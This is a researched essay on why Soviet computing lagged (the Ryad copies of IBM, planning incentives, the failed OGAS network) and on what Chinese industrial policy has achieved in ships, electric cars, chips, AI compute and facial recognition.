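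By the early 1960s Soviet officials wanted computers for record keeping, which required a family of compatible machines. With such a family, a small railroad yard could write its programs for the smallest model and run them unchanged on a larger one when its traffic grew. The first Soviet attempt, the three models of the Ural-10 series, appeared in 1965. They were hard to program and poorly suited to data processing, and Goodman doubts that factories made more than 1,000 of them. IBM released its own compatible family, the System/360, at about the same time and had built more than 35,000 by 1970.

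The Soviet government announced a new family of computers, called Ryad ("row" or "series"), at the end of 1967. It pressed its allies to join the project. Some argued for a homegrown design out of national pride, but by about 1969 the partners had settled on the architecture of IBM's System/360. East Germany was already copying it, and IBM and its customers had written billions of dollars' worth of software for it. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) gives even more weight to the Soviet wish to avoid risk by choosing a proven design.

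Moscow could not fully command its allies, either. Poland preferred to continue with its own machines, which it based on British ones. Hungary built a Ryad from a French design, and Czechoslovakia modified a computer of its own. Neither machine was fully compatible with the rest of the Ryad family, although compatibility was the point of the project. Goodman describes the Czechoslovak model as a political compromise to keep the country in the project.

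The Soviet bloc took about as long to copy IBM's computers as IBM had taken to develop them, even though copying a working machine looks like an ideal task for one of Gerschenkron's latecomers. In 1971 a senior Soviet planner hinted that 12,000 to 15,000 of the copies, called Ryads, would be available over the next five years. The bloc built about 1,700, according to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977). Integrated circuits (several transistors on one chip) were scarce, and the military took the best ones first. Workers wired the machines by hand and tested them with voltmeters, while most Western producers used computers for testing. The finished machines had only about a quarter of the planned memory.

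The East German model was the exception. East German engineers took apart an IBM computer, measured the parts and spent at least 7,000 person-years getting their copy ready for production. The copy ran IBM's operating system without changes, and an American manufacturer who examined it reportedly found it highly reliable.

The next table shows how long each generation took to reach the Soviet bloc. The later dates come from Goodman and the CIA, including its *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985).

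| Technology | In the West | In the Soviet bloc | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-program computer | 1948 | 1951 | 3 years |
| IBM System/360 and its copy, Ryad | 1965 | 1972 | 7 years |
| IBM System/370 and its copy, Ryad-2 | 1970–71 | About 1979 | 8 years |
| American microprocessors and their Soviet copies | Mid- to late 1970s | Early 1980s | 4 to 7 years |
| Commercial supercomputer | 1976 | 1985 at the earliest | At least 9 years |

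These lags measure first adoption, and the gap in diffusion was larger. The CIA's 1985 report dated each technology by the first delivery of a comparable civilian product. Its analysts thought that counting volume and quality as well would put the United States at least several more years ahead, and they expected the American lead to widen during the rest of the decade.

### Personal computers

A microprocessor puts a computer's central processor on a single chip, which makes a personal computer possible. Soviet factories had a copy of Intel's 8080, a chip used in some of the first personal computers, by about 1977, three years after the original. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983. The CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, or roughly 60,000 to 600,000.

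Low volume also made quality harder to improve. American chipmakers credited much of their progress to making chips in huge numbers, which helped them quickly find the steps that ruined the most chips. Soviet factories made too few to learn as quickly.

The Soviet Agat, a personal computer modeled on Apple's machines, appeared more than five years after the Apple II went on sale in 1977. By then Soviet factories lacked the equipment to make the newest Western chips, even when they had the drawings.

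Mainframes suit a command economy better than personal computers do, because a planner can decide which few thousand institutes and factories get one. A personal computer is useful to millions of people for reasons a planner can't list. According to the CIA, some officials also feared that opponents of the regime could use computers and that the spread of computers would loosen the state's control of information. Milner found a similar fear of the internet in later autocracies.

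### Why factories did not want computers

*The Innovation Decision in Soviet Industry* (1976), by the economist Joseph Berliner, is the classic study of this problem. Soviet enterprises worked to annual targets, usually for the quantity they produced, and managers who met the target earned a bonus. A manager who beat it by a wide margin could expect a higher target the next year, which economists call the ratchet effect.

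Suppose a Soviet factory has to make 10,000 pumps a year. Installing a computer to schedule its work would cut output by 500 pumps in the first year, then raise it to 10,500 a year. The manager would miss the first year's target and lose the bonus. After the second year, the planners would raise the target to 10,500, and the manager would need the computer just to earn the old bonus. A manager who never installs it keeps the bonus every year, and no competitor will take the factory's customers. Soft budgets, which Kornai blamed for the same caution, made delay even safer because the state covered factories' losses.

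A computer could also expose how a factory worked. Soviet managers kept production going with unofficial deals, such as swapping supplies with another enterprise, that did not appear in the official accounts. Goodman asks whether a manager would dare to enter such deals into a machine that left a trail for auditors. If the manager left them out, the computer would be managing the factory with data that did not match how it actually ran.

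Computer factories also worked to targets. A plant's most important target might be the number of central processors it made, so managers gave lower priority to printers and tape drives, which had a less important target. They had little incentive to provide service. Factories delivered machines with many defects, and many customers had to install the machines themselves and write their own programs. Repairs that took hours or days in the United States could take a year. Users who fixed their own computers often changed the circuits, so programs from other users no longer ran on them.

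An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran an expensive Ryad for three years in a room without air conditioning. It broke down from overheating and worked three hours a day instead of the planned 15. A computer at a branch of the institute had stood idle since 1974. Goodman took these cases from the Soviet press, which had reason to print the worst ones, but the CIA found milder versions of the same problem across the country. It reported that Soviet computers ran 11 or 12 hours a day, while Western firms considered at least 16 necessary to justify the cost, and that Soviet computers needed two and a half to three times as many staff as Western ones.

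The shortage of computers eventually gave way to a shortage of support for them. Goodman wrote in 1979 that the Soviet Union produced more hardware than any country except the United States, counting American companies abroad, and more computers than it could adequately support. Central direction had raised production considerably but had not given factories a reason to use the computers they received.

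### The same pattern in steel

In *Innovation and Dynamism*, Kornai compared how quickly socialist and capitalist countries took up continuous steel casting. This process casts molten steel into one long strand, which wastes less metal and energy than casting separate ingots and reheating them. Soviet engineers were among its pioneers, and in 1970 the Soviet Union and the United States each made about the same share of their steel this way, a few percent. By the late 1980s Japan used the process for more than nine-tenths of its steel and the United States for more than half, while the Soviet Union used it for less than a fifth.

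Steel is a useful comparison because it lacks some of the special features of computing. It had been a Soviet priority since Stalin's first plans, it came from a limited number of large plants, and a new casting method did not threaten the state's control of information. Yet the method spread slowly. The target system may be part of the reason, because managers whose targets were set in tons of crude steel gained little from a process that saved metal. American steelmakers were also far slower than the Japanese to adopt the method, so private ownership did not guarantee speed.

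### OGAS and the rival ministries

Some Soviet scientists hoped that computers could fix economic planning. By 1960 about three million officials were keeping track of the economy, according to the New East Digital Archive. Anatoly Kitov, an army colonel and computing specialist, proposed a network of computer centers that would serve the military in wartime and process economic data in peacetime. According to Gerovitch's *Computer Networks in the Soviet Union*, the armed forces did not want civilian work on their machines, and the proposal was not adopted.

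Viktor Glushkov, who directed a large cybernetics institute in Kiev, took up the idea in the 1960s. His plan became known as OGAS, from the Russian initials for a nationwide automated system to manage the economy. Computer centers across the country would gather data from enterprises and pass it up to Moscow, so planners could see what factories were doing and plan better. Glushkov believed the system would return five times its cost in the first 15 years.

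OGAS, Glushkov's proposed computer network, would have given whoever ran it a great deal of information about other agencies. It came under the Central Statistical Administration, and the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, saw this as a threat to his own ministry. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* recounts that Glushkov put the plan to the Politburo, the party's highest decision-making body, on October 1, 1970, a year after the United States launched ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, and Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister, likely supported the plan, but neither attended. Garbuzov opposed it, and the Politburo refused to fund it. The party congress the next year endorsed only local management systems. Glushkov later proposed another network, which also never got enough money.

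The media historian Benjamin Peters concludes in *How Not to Network a Nation* that the superpowers had in a sense swapped roles. He attributes ARPANET to well-managed government subsidies and collaboration among researchers, and the Soviet failures to uncontrolled competition among institutions that put their own interests first. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, follows the Soviet network proposals through repeated rounds of debate and revision inside the state. The children of Kitov and Glushkov also blame a bureaucracy that did not want to change its methods. They have a family interest in that conclusion, but the more detached historians largely agree.

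A command state can therefore fail to control its own agencies. Ministries had resources and friends at the top, and a leader who needed their cooperation in other matters could not fight them all at once. The bomb project escaped this problem because Stalin wanted it badly and put Beria in charge. OGAS had no such patron. Kitov and Kitova report that a computerized management system their fathers created for the Ministry of Radio Industry became a model for nine defense ministries, so agencies would adopt computers when they could keep control of them.

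Comparing OGAS with ARPANET makes the Soviet state look worse than it should, because ARPANET began as a small network for researchers, whereas OGAS was supposed to help run an entire economy. Even with more money, OGAS might have disappointed its supporters. Factories had good reason to send Moscow false figures, and a network would have delivered them faster. A smaller network for scientists would have been more realistic, but every Soviet attempt to build a nationwide network between 1959 and 1989 failed, including some much less ambitious than OGAS.

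### Why the party did not fix the problem

Soviet leaders knew about these problems, since newspapers printed users' complaints and the five-year plan for 1971–75 called for better manuals and service. According to Goodman, a real solution would have needed many independent firms selling repairs, software and advice to thousands of computer users in every ministry. If that worked, people would ask why other industries couldn't have the same freedom. The party hoped computers would make the existing system efficient enough to avoid this kind of reform.

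Soviet leaders wanted computers and spent heavily on them, unlike the rulers who block a technology in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, but they rejected the economic freedom that would have helped computers spread. This is the clearest link between Soviet computing and authoritarian rule, as distinct from central planning. Secrecy and travel restrictions did similar harm. Soviet specialists read Western journals but could seldom visit the people who wrote for them, and specialists in different institutes often duplicated each other's work without knowing it. An elected government could in principle have planned its economy without these restrictions, but if Kornai is right that lasting central planning requires a dictatorship, the distinction between authoritarian rule and central planning makes little practical difference.

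### Export controls, poverty and copying

Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In 1971 the CIA reported that the controls had kept the Soviet Union from buying the equipment it "desperately" needed to mass-produce integrated circuits. The controls must have hurt Soviet computing, probably more so in the 1980s, when the United States tightened the rules and copying a chip without the right machines became nearly impossible. But the American lead was already overwhelming in the mid-1960s, before integrated circuits mattered much, and the controls can't explain why Soviet factories left working computers idle.

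In December 1976, a Japanese firm handed over a complete plant it had built in Yerevan, the capital of Soviet Armenia, to make plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory. The plant could produce 120 million bits a year but made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 percent of its capacity. The CIA's 1985 report attributes the shortfall to the poor quality of Soviet metals, not to the Japanese machines. One case is not conclusive, but it suggests that buying technology would not have closed the gap without better suppliers.

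East Germany is better evidence for the importance of access. It had the same kind of regime and planned economy as the Soviet Union and, on paper, faced the same export controls, yet it made the best Ryads. The CIA attributed this to East Germany's close cooperation with West German manufacturers. If isolation from the West explains much of the difference between East Germany and the Soviet Union, it may also explain part of the difference between the Soviet Union and the United States. But the Soviet government imposed some of that isolation itself by restricting travel, so isolation is only partly separate from the political system as an explanation.

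Lower income must also have mattered, since poorer countries buy fewer computers and clerks are cheaper there. But American income per head was perhaps three times the Soviet level, while the United States had 13 times as many computers per head in 1970. Low income also doesn't easily explain why computers stood idle after the state had paid for them, although a richer country would have had more trained staff to run them.

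The Soviet Union was already behind when it decided to copy IBM, and its homegrown Ural-10 series had disappointed. Some people blame the decision, which pushed aside original designers such as Lebedev. Copying did ensure that the bloc would stay behind, because its engineers had to wait for IBM's next model before they could start. Japanese companies also built IBM-compatible machines and were the most successful at it, according to Goodman. Unlike Soviet factories, they competed with IBM for customers, so they had to match its quality and service.

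### Military computing and the misjudging of Soviet power

The armed forces and the space program did much better. Kitov's M-100, a military computer that passed its state tests in 1959, performed 100,000 operations a second, making it the fastest in the country and one of the most powerful in the world. The CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities* concludes that the Soviet nuclear, missile and space programs had met their computing needs, although probably with less sophisticated machines than some American programs used. General-purpose Ryads made up less than a fifth of the value of Soviet computer output in 1975, and much of the rest was military or specialized equipment.

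This success fits the conditions that favor central command. A missile designer knows what the computer must calculate, can test the result and has enough influence to get a broken machine repaired. But the wider weakness in computing still affected the priority programs. Goodman says that the space program ran on a "computing shoestring", which was one reason it fell behind the American one. By 1985 the CIA thought that Soviet forces also trailed in putting computers into weapons, partly because their designers preferred simpler systems. When the civilian industry makes few good chips and trains few programmers, even priority programs have less to choose from.

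Outside observers often judged the whole country by these programs. According to Gerovitch, an adviser in the Kennedy White House warned in 1962, a year after Yuri Gagarin's flight, that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would give the country "a tremendous advantage". In 1970, the Soviet Union had about one computer for every 11 in the United States.

In a 2023 paper on scientific and technological power, Ding argues that analysts misjudge some countries because they usually look at the capacity to innovate, such as research spending, scientists and famous breakthroughs. This misleads them when a country is much better at inventing things than at spreading them, which he calls a "diffusion deficit". His main historical example is the Soviet Union of the early Cold War. It looked like a rising scientific superpower because its research was strong, but its economy made poor use of what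 its scientists knew.

Soviet computing fits this account well, although only the first computers and a few machines such as the BESM-6 came close to the frontier. It fits Ding's emphasis on training less well. The shortage of programmers and repair staff was severe, but training more of them would not have helped much in a factory whose manager had good reason not to use the computer.

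## What has Chinese industrial policy sped up, and what has it not?

Since 1978, China's government has mostly given up Soviet-style planning and instead makes it profitable for firms to enter the industries it favors. *Industrial Policy in China*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund working paper by Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, estimates the cost at about 4 percent of GDP a year. The results vary widely by industry. China became the largest shipbuilder within a few years and now makes most of the world's electric cars, but it still can't make the most advanced chips in large numbers.

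### How the policy works

The central government names favored industries in its five-year plans, and ministries follow with funds, rules and purchases. Most of the work then falls to 31 provincial-level governments, 333 prefectures (mostly cities) and nearly 3,000 counties. The Communist Party decides which officials win promotion at every level, so mayors have a career incentive to attract favored industries. When the plan for 2006–2010 named shipbuilding a strategic industry, twelve provinces gave it priority in their own plans, and Jiangsu set up dedicated banks to lend to shipyards on easy terms.

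Fang, Li and Lu (2025), in *Decoding China's Industrial Policies*, used language models to sort three million government documents from 2000 to 2022 and found about 768,000 that dealt with industrial policy. The central government issued 13 percent of them, provinces 45 percent and cities 39 percent. Local governments gave firms more direct help, using subsidies in about 48 percent of their documents, compared with 25 percent of central ones. The central government more often controlled who could enter a market (42 percent of its documents) and used trade protection (19 percent).

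Many policy ideas also start locally. *Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2025) traced the origins of 115,679 policies of all kinds between 2004 and 2020. Of the policies local governments were carrying out, 82 percent had begun locally, and about three-quarters of those spread from place to place without the central government ever adopting them. Because a minor city program counts the same as a national plan, these figures may overstate local power.

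China is therefore a poor example of a command economy. Firms, many of them private, make their own choices, and the state changes which ones are profitable. A company that one city turns away can often get land and loans from another. The system is authoritarian in that officials compete to please the party rather than voters.

Since 2013, central control over Chinese industrial policy has increased. Luo and colleagues found that the share of top-down policies in local programs rose by 40 percent, and that the party stopped promoting officials for new ideas and began promoting those who carried out central policies most actively. Top-down industrial policies fitted local supply chains and private investors' plans less well than local policies did, and policies that fitted better did more to raise output, patents and exports. The same party ruled throughout, so regime type can't explain these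 results.

Central direction also helped policies spread. Officials competing for the same promotion were reluctant to adopt each other's policies, since that would make a rival look good, but they had no such worry about orders from Beijing. Luo and colleagues judge that the losses from poor fit outweighed this benefit, though they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. They also measured fit partly by whether an industry already had suppliers nearby, which would understate the value of a policy meant to bring an industry to a new place.

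Fang and colleagues found the opposite problem, that cities in the same province copied each other too much. The two results may be compatible, because the copying cities were also more likely to follow the governments above them. When Beijing or a province names an industry, dozens of cities rush into it. According to *What Two Decades of Data Reveal About China’s Industrial Policy*, a seminar report from SCCEI, a Stanford research center on the Chinese economy, firms in the copying cities gained less in sales, profits and productivity than firms in cities that designed their own policies.

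### Shipbuilding

Shipbuilding is the best-measured case. China made less than 10 percent of the world's ships around 2000. In 2002 Premier Zhu Rongji said the country hoped to become the world's largest shipbuilder by 2015, and in 2006 the government set output targets for 2010 and 2015. The industry met both targets several years early.

*Industrial Policy Implementation* (Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur, 2025) estimates how much of this the subsidies caused. Governments rarely publish such subsidies, so the paper infers them from shipyards' behavior. It estimates the yards' costs before and after the policy began, compares them with costs in other countries where possible, and treats the unexplained fall as subsidy. Anything else that lowered Chinese costs at the same time would therefore count as subsidy too. The paper then simulates the industry with and without the support.

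| 2006–2013 | With subsidies | Without subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| China's share of the world market | 42% | 29% |
| South Korea's share | 39% | 48% |
| Japan's share | 20% | 23% |
| Firms entering the Chinese industry | 143 | 64 |
| Investment by Chinese yards (billion yuan) | 80 | 33 |

China's support for its shipbuilders cost about 624 billion yuan ($91 billion), or nearly half of the industry's revenue in those years. About 70 percent of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built, and the other 30 percent added to world output. Over the long run, Chinese shipbuilders gained 18 yuan in profit for every 100 yuan of subsidy. Foreign shipowners got much of the benefit, because the extra supply made ships cheaper.

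Most of the money, 431 billion yuan, helped new firms enter, for example with cheap land. This attracted small, high-cost yards, many of which later stood idle. If the government had used only investment subsidies, which larger and more efficient yards tended to take up, the return would have been 74 yuan per 100 spent. The timing was also poor, because the state handed out 90 percent of the money during the 2006–2008 boom, when yards were already nearly full and expansion was expensive.

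To target its support better, the government later stopped new firms from entering and in 2013 began publishing a "White List" of yards that would get priority. Barwick and colleagues calculated which 56 yards would have earned the most, and only 31 of them were on the government's list of 56, which favored state-owned firms. Even so, targeting greatly improved returns in their simulation. Subsidies returned 71 yuan per 100 when only the best 56 yards received them, compared with 37 when every yard did.

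Governments often defend such losses by arguing that firms in a young industry learn as they produce. Barwick and colleagues found no sign of such learning in Chinese shipbuilding, where most yards made types of ship that had existed for decades. They did find that the additional ships lowered freight rates and raised China's trade by about 5 percent, and that the yards that build warships also expanded, though the military data are limited. A government that mainly wanted cheap shipping and a larger navy might consider the money well spent.

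Japan and South Korea subsidized shipbuilding before China did. Japan did so after the Second World War and became the leading producer, and South Korea followed in the 1970s and 1980s. Japan was a democracy, while South Korea was under military-backed rule for most of that time. Whether a country can build a shipbuilding industry with public money doesn't seem to depend on regime type, although China may have been willing to tolerate larger losses.

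### Subsidies and productivity across firms

Shipbuilding might be an unusually wasteful case. Branstetter, Li and Ren looked at companies across the economy in *Picking Winners?* (2022). Since 2007 China has required firms listed on its stock exchanges to report their cash subsidies, and the reported total rose from $4 billion that year to $29 billion in 2018.

Branstetter and colleagues found no evidence that the Chinese state is good at backing winners. Less productive firms received more subsidies, and their productivity tended to grow more slowly afterward. Even subsidies labeled as support for research or new equipment showed no positive effect on productivity. Employment rose in the year of the subsidy, which suggests that officials often wanted to support jobs. The best predictor of a subsidy was a firm's size, according to SCCEI's *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth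 in China?*

These findings are correlations, as Branstetter and colleagues acknowledge. If officials rescue firms in trouble, the subsidized firms would do badly afterward even if the money helped them. The data also leave out cheap loans, tax breaks and land, as well as all unlisted companies. Small young firms might benefit more, but studies of a national fund for them have had mixed results. One found that its grants were associated with higher productivity, while another, which used the fund's internal records, found no effect on patents or survival.

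Garcia-Macia and colleagues tried to capture more of the support by adding land sale records to company accounts. They estimate that industrial policy lowers China's total factor productivity by about 1.2 percent because it keeps labor and capital in less productive uses. That is a modest loss for a policy that costs 4 percent of GDP a year. But estimates like this may miss slow gains, such as those from learning in the battery industry.

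### Electric vehicles

China spent decades trying to catch up in gasoline cars. It required foreign carmakers to share ownership of their factories with Chinese partners, who were supposed to learn from them, but the economist Sabrina Howell concluded that this policy backfired. Electric cars offered a new start because foreign companies' experience with engines mattered less. Ilaria Mazzocco (2023), in testimony to a US congressional commission, stressed that government support for electric cars coincided with rapid improvements in batteries, and that many foreign carmakers had dismissed the technology until recently.

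Scott Kennedy estimates in *China's EV Sector* that the government spent $230.8 billion on the industry between 2009 and 2023. NBC Los Angeles' *China has spent at least $230 billion to build its EV industry* reports that this equaled 18.8 percent of electric car sales over the period.

| Type of support, 2009–2023 | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| Exemption from sales tax | 117.6 |
| Rebates to buyers | 65.7 |
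| Research and development | 25.0 |
| Government purchases | 18.0 |
| Charging and other infrastructure | 4.5 |

About four-fifths of this money reached the industry through buyers, as rebates and tax exemptions. A carmaker therefore gained from a rebate only if somebody bought its car, whereas under the shipbuilding policy a yard got cheap land before it had sold any ships. Kennedy's categories leave out the cheap land and credit that cities also gave carmakers, so the share of all support that went through buyers is probably smaller.

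Policy sped up progress most in batteries. In *Drive Down the Cost*, Barwick, Kwon and colleagues found that battery costs fell by about 9.2 percent (the "learning rate") each time a maker's accumulated output doubled, apart from other causes such as cheaper materials. A firm that has made eight times as many batteries as a rival has doubled its output three more times, so its costs should be about 25 percent lower.

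The Chinese government steered this learning toward its own companies by subsidizing only cars with domestic batteries. SCCEI's *It's Not Just Subsidies* describes how this helped the Chinese firms BYD and CATL scale up quickly and cut costs faster than rivals such as Panasonic and Samsung. These gains came at the expense of buyers and foreign suppliers. If the government had introduced the rule five years later, it would have harmed China too, presumably because shutting out foreign batteries pays off only while domestic makers still have a lot to learn.

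However, policy does not explain which companies succeeded. BYD and CATL are private, and the large state-owned carmakers had access to the same rebates. Xing, Liu and Zhang credit the industry's success to both policy and markets. Intense competition and a dense network of suppliers drove costs down. The government paid for chargers, set standards and opened the market further, allowing Tesla, for example, to build a wholly owned factory in Shanghai. Kennedy, quoted in Quartz, thinks Chinese support usually lasts too long and goes to too many firms.

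Democracies can also speed up the adoption of electric cars. Norway exempted them from heavy taxes on new cars, and about nine in ten new cars sold there in 2024 were electric, compared with roughly half in China, whose figure includes plug-in hybrids. But Norway imported its cars, while China also built an industry to make them. Public money may also increase innovation in that industry. Barwick, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policies and Innovation*, found that carmakers and battery firms around the world that received 10 percent more in incentives for electric vehicles filed about 4 percent more patents in the field.

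### Semiconductors

The Chinese government has given chips higher priority than ships or cars, but its spending on them has achieved much less. Its main tool is a national investment fund, known as the Big Fund, which buys shares in chip companies. The fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, or roughly $95 billion in all. Local governments and state banks added more. By comparison, the Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, spent about $30 billion on plants and equipment in 2024 alone.

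Made in China 2025, a 2015 government plan, called for China to make 40 percent of its core components and key materials by 2020 and 70 percent by 2025. Observers have usually applied these targets to chips. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China made about 16 percent, by value, of the chips the country used in 2020. Foreign companies owned many of those factories, and Chinese firms supplied only about 6 percent of the chips used. Later estimates are higher but still far below 70 percent.

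Some of the money went to bad projects. Hongxin, a company in Wuhan, announced in 2017 that it would invest about 128 billion yuan to make advanced chips. It ran out of money, the local government took it over, and it closed in 2021 without producing any. Tsinghua Unigroup, a national champion, defaulted on its debts in 2020. In 2022 investigators detained the Big Fund's general manager and several other executives on suspicion of corruption, and in 2025 a court gave Unigroup's former chairman a suspended death sentence. Local officials wanted a chip factory for the same reason they had wanted shipyards, but they were even less able to judge whether a company could build what it promised.

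China became the largest shipbuilder despite wasteful spending, so waste can't fully explain its trouble with advanced chips. Unlike a shipyard, an advanced chip factory needs machines that very few companies can make. Only the Dutch firm ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns, and the Netherlands has never allowed it to ship one to China. American rules have also restricted sales of other chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese factories can make fairly advanced chips on older machines by printing the pattern in several passes, but each pass adds cost and raises the chance of a fault.

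The strongest evidence that these controls matter comes from memory chips. In 2022 Yangtze Memory, which the Big Fund had backed, was selling flash memory as advanced as any on the market. State money had brought a Chinese firm to the frontier in at least one kind of chip. That December the United States put the company on a trade blacklist, and it then had to stay at the frontier without its normal supply of American equipment.

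### AI chips made in China

The best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips is Huawei's Ascend series. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reported that it lagged in performance and production volume, and that developers had trained fewer than ten models on Huawei hardware. Software is another obstacle, because most AI developers write their programs with American tools. The Chinese government is paying companies to develop replacements.

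Huawei makes up for weaker chips by linking more of them together. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated in April 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 chips did about 1.7 times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's leading 72-chip system, but used about four times as much electricity. This approach suits China, which can build power stations more easily than it can buy the lithography machines needed to make advanced chips. But it also uses many more chips, which are scarcer in China than electricity.

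Estimates of Huawei's output differ. A US export control official told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best existing model in 2026, roughly twice its 2025 output. Huawei also announced new chips for 2026, 2027 and 2028 that use memory of its own design, since Washington had restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, published in the summer of 2026, still described China as short of AI computing power, with Chinese companies making up part of the shortage through data centers in Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

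Policies that help Chinese chipmakers can also slow down Chinese AI companies. Beijing's city government pays 40 percent of an AI company's computing bill if the company uses Chinese chips and 30 percent if it uses foreign ones. The company pays the remaining 60 or 70 percent, so the Chinese option is cheaper as long as it does at least 86 percent as much work for the same list price. The larger subsidy brings domestic chipmakers customers, but a company that accepts a worse chip to get it may develop its models more slowly. RAND describes this as a choice between progress now and resilience to sanctions later.

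### Subsidized compute and idle data centers

AI policy follows the same model as the rest of Chinese industrial policy. The central government started a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) and requires provinces to match the money they receive. Cities compete for companies, many by issuing vouchers that cover 30 to 60 percent of the cost of renting AI chips. The vouchers are usually worth between $140,000 and $200,000, but Hangzhou, the home of DeepSeek and Alibaba, has offered as much as $1.1 million. RAND nevertheless credits most of the growth in Chinese AI to private companies.

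The most centralized part is the National Integrated Computing Network, which the government's planning commission launched in 2022. Coastal cities have most of the demand for computing, while inland provinces have land and cheap power. The plan calls for eight computing hubs and ten clusters of data centers, linked so that a company in Shanghai can train a model on machines in Inner Mongolia.

Guizhou, a poor mountainous province with a lot of hydropower, shows that this approach is good at supplying data centers with electricity. The local power company built five substations and 130 transmission lines for one data center cluster, and a larger substation is under construction. American developers can wait up to a decade for permits and a grid connection. But Guizhou's data centers have relatively little computing power. American Affairs estimates that the province's more than fifty data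 centers together have the equivalent of about 47,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a quarter of what the American company xAI has at a single site in Memphis.

China has also had idle computing capacity and shortages at the same time. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review, citing Chinese business media, reported that up to 80 percent of the country's newly built computing capacity was unused. Three months later, RAND noted that ByteDance and Baidu were complaining that they had too little. Investors and local governments had bought chips in small batches and put them in remote places, but training a large model takes thousands of similar chips working together, and answering users' questions takes machines close to the users. The 80 percent figure is rough, and the problem may have eased, since demand for data centers in Guizhou's main cluster was rising quickly in early 2025.

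In July 2025 Xi Jinping himself criticized the duplication, naming AI, computing power and electric vehicles and asking, "Do all provinces in the country have to develop industries in these directions?" His government had listed all three as priorities, and its promotion system rewarded officials for pursuing them. A planner with full control could have put the scarce chips in a few large clusters, but China's mix of central goals and local competition spread them out.

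### Government data and facial recognition

The strongest case for a specifically authoritarian advantage comes from surveillance. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman argue that a state that watches its citizens closely can speed up innovation in AI, because it collects data that private firms can't get. A company that wins a contract to recognize faces for Chinese police can train its software on video from their huge networks of street cameras, then reuse what it learns in products for shops and banks.

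To test this, they compared facial recognition firms that won police contracts in places with many cameras with firms that won contracts in places with few. Both kinds of firm gained money and a prestigious customer, so any later difference between them would probably come from the data. The firms with access to more data went on to develop considerably more commercial software. A later study with Andrew Kao found that local unrest led police to buy more facial recognition, that the purchases reduced later unrest, and that the companies with the contracts innovated more afterward.

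Chinese companies also sell the technology abroad. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) collected 1,636 international facial recognition deals from 2008 to 2021. China had the most, with 250, followed by the United States with 215. Autocracies and weak democracies made up 44 percent of China's deals, compared with 24 percent of America's. China's lead in the number of deals is modest, and the count comes mostly from company announcements and doesn't measure how much each deal was worth.

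The advantage does not seem to carry far beyond surveillance. Beraja and colleagues compared facial recognition with other advanced technologies, such as robotics and genomics, and found none in which China dominated exports to the same extent. Facial recognition is unusual in that the state is the largest customer and owns the best data, and the same software is useful to private buyers.

Large language models lack most of these features. Developers train them mainly on text from the internet and books, which governments don't control the way police control camera footage, and most of the customers are private. Medical AI is a closer match because the state holds many health records, but so do democracies with public health systems. An authoritarian government may find it easier to give these records to companies without asking patients, which is faster, but a democracy could gain much of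 the same advantage by changing its privacy laws.

### Known products and foreign choke points

Chinese policy has worked fastest when firms could improve or cut their costs by building more. Shipyards already knew how to make bulk carriers, so subsidies quickly led to more ships. The gains were largest in bulk carriers, and Chinese yards received few orders in that period for the most advanced ships, such as gas carriers, for which Japanese and South Korean firms had most of the patents and expertise.

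Electric car batteries show that state support can work before a product is mature. Batteries were improving quickly when China entered the market, but Chinese firms could buy or make the equipment, and they learned from every large order. The distance-to-frontier model would predict that state support loses its value as firms approach the frontier. In batteries it continued to work, probably because of this learning and because subsidized firms still had to compete for buyers.

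Makers of advanced chips also improve by producing in volume, but they can't do that without the right machines. A fast-moving frontier and a foreign monopoly on equipment have together been much harder to overcome than either alone. How long this will last is uncertain. Chinese chip factories once preferred foreign machines and had little reason to try early, faulty domestic ones. Export controls have taken away that choice, much as the battery rule removed Panasonic as an option. RAND expects the controls to strengthen parts of China's chip industry for this reason, while slowing China's progress in AI in the meantime.

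## Is China or the United States putting AI to use faster?

A shortage of advanced chips holds back Chinese AI laboratories, but a country can benefit from AI without building the best models. The figures do not clearly support the view, held by many commentators by 2026, that the United States was inventing AI while China was putting it to use. China is far ahead in factory robots and the United States in business software, and surveys of companies in the two countries give conflicting results.

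### The claim that China leads

Kevin Rudd told a conference in October 2026 that China was many steps ahead in bringing AI into the real economy. Rudd is a former prime minister of Australia who was its ambassador in Washington until mid-2026 and now heads the Asia Society, a think tank, according to ZDFheute's *Ex-Regierungschef Australiens fordert mehr Härte gegen China*. A November 2026 Foreign Affairs article disputes his remark, according to a Russian-language summary by the Azerbaijani news site Minval.

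Others share Rudd's view. In the August 2026 podcast *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, Patterson and Mallaby questioned whether American success in AI was inevitable. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Selina Xu, who argue that the pursuit of human-level AI distracts American companies while Chinese ones concentrate on near-term uses.

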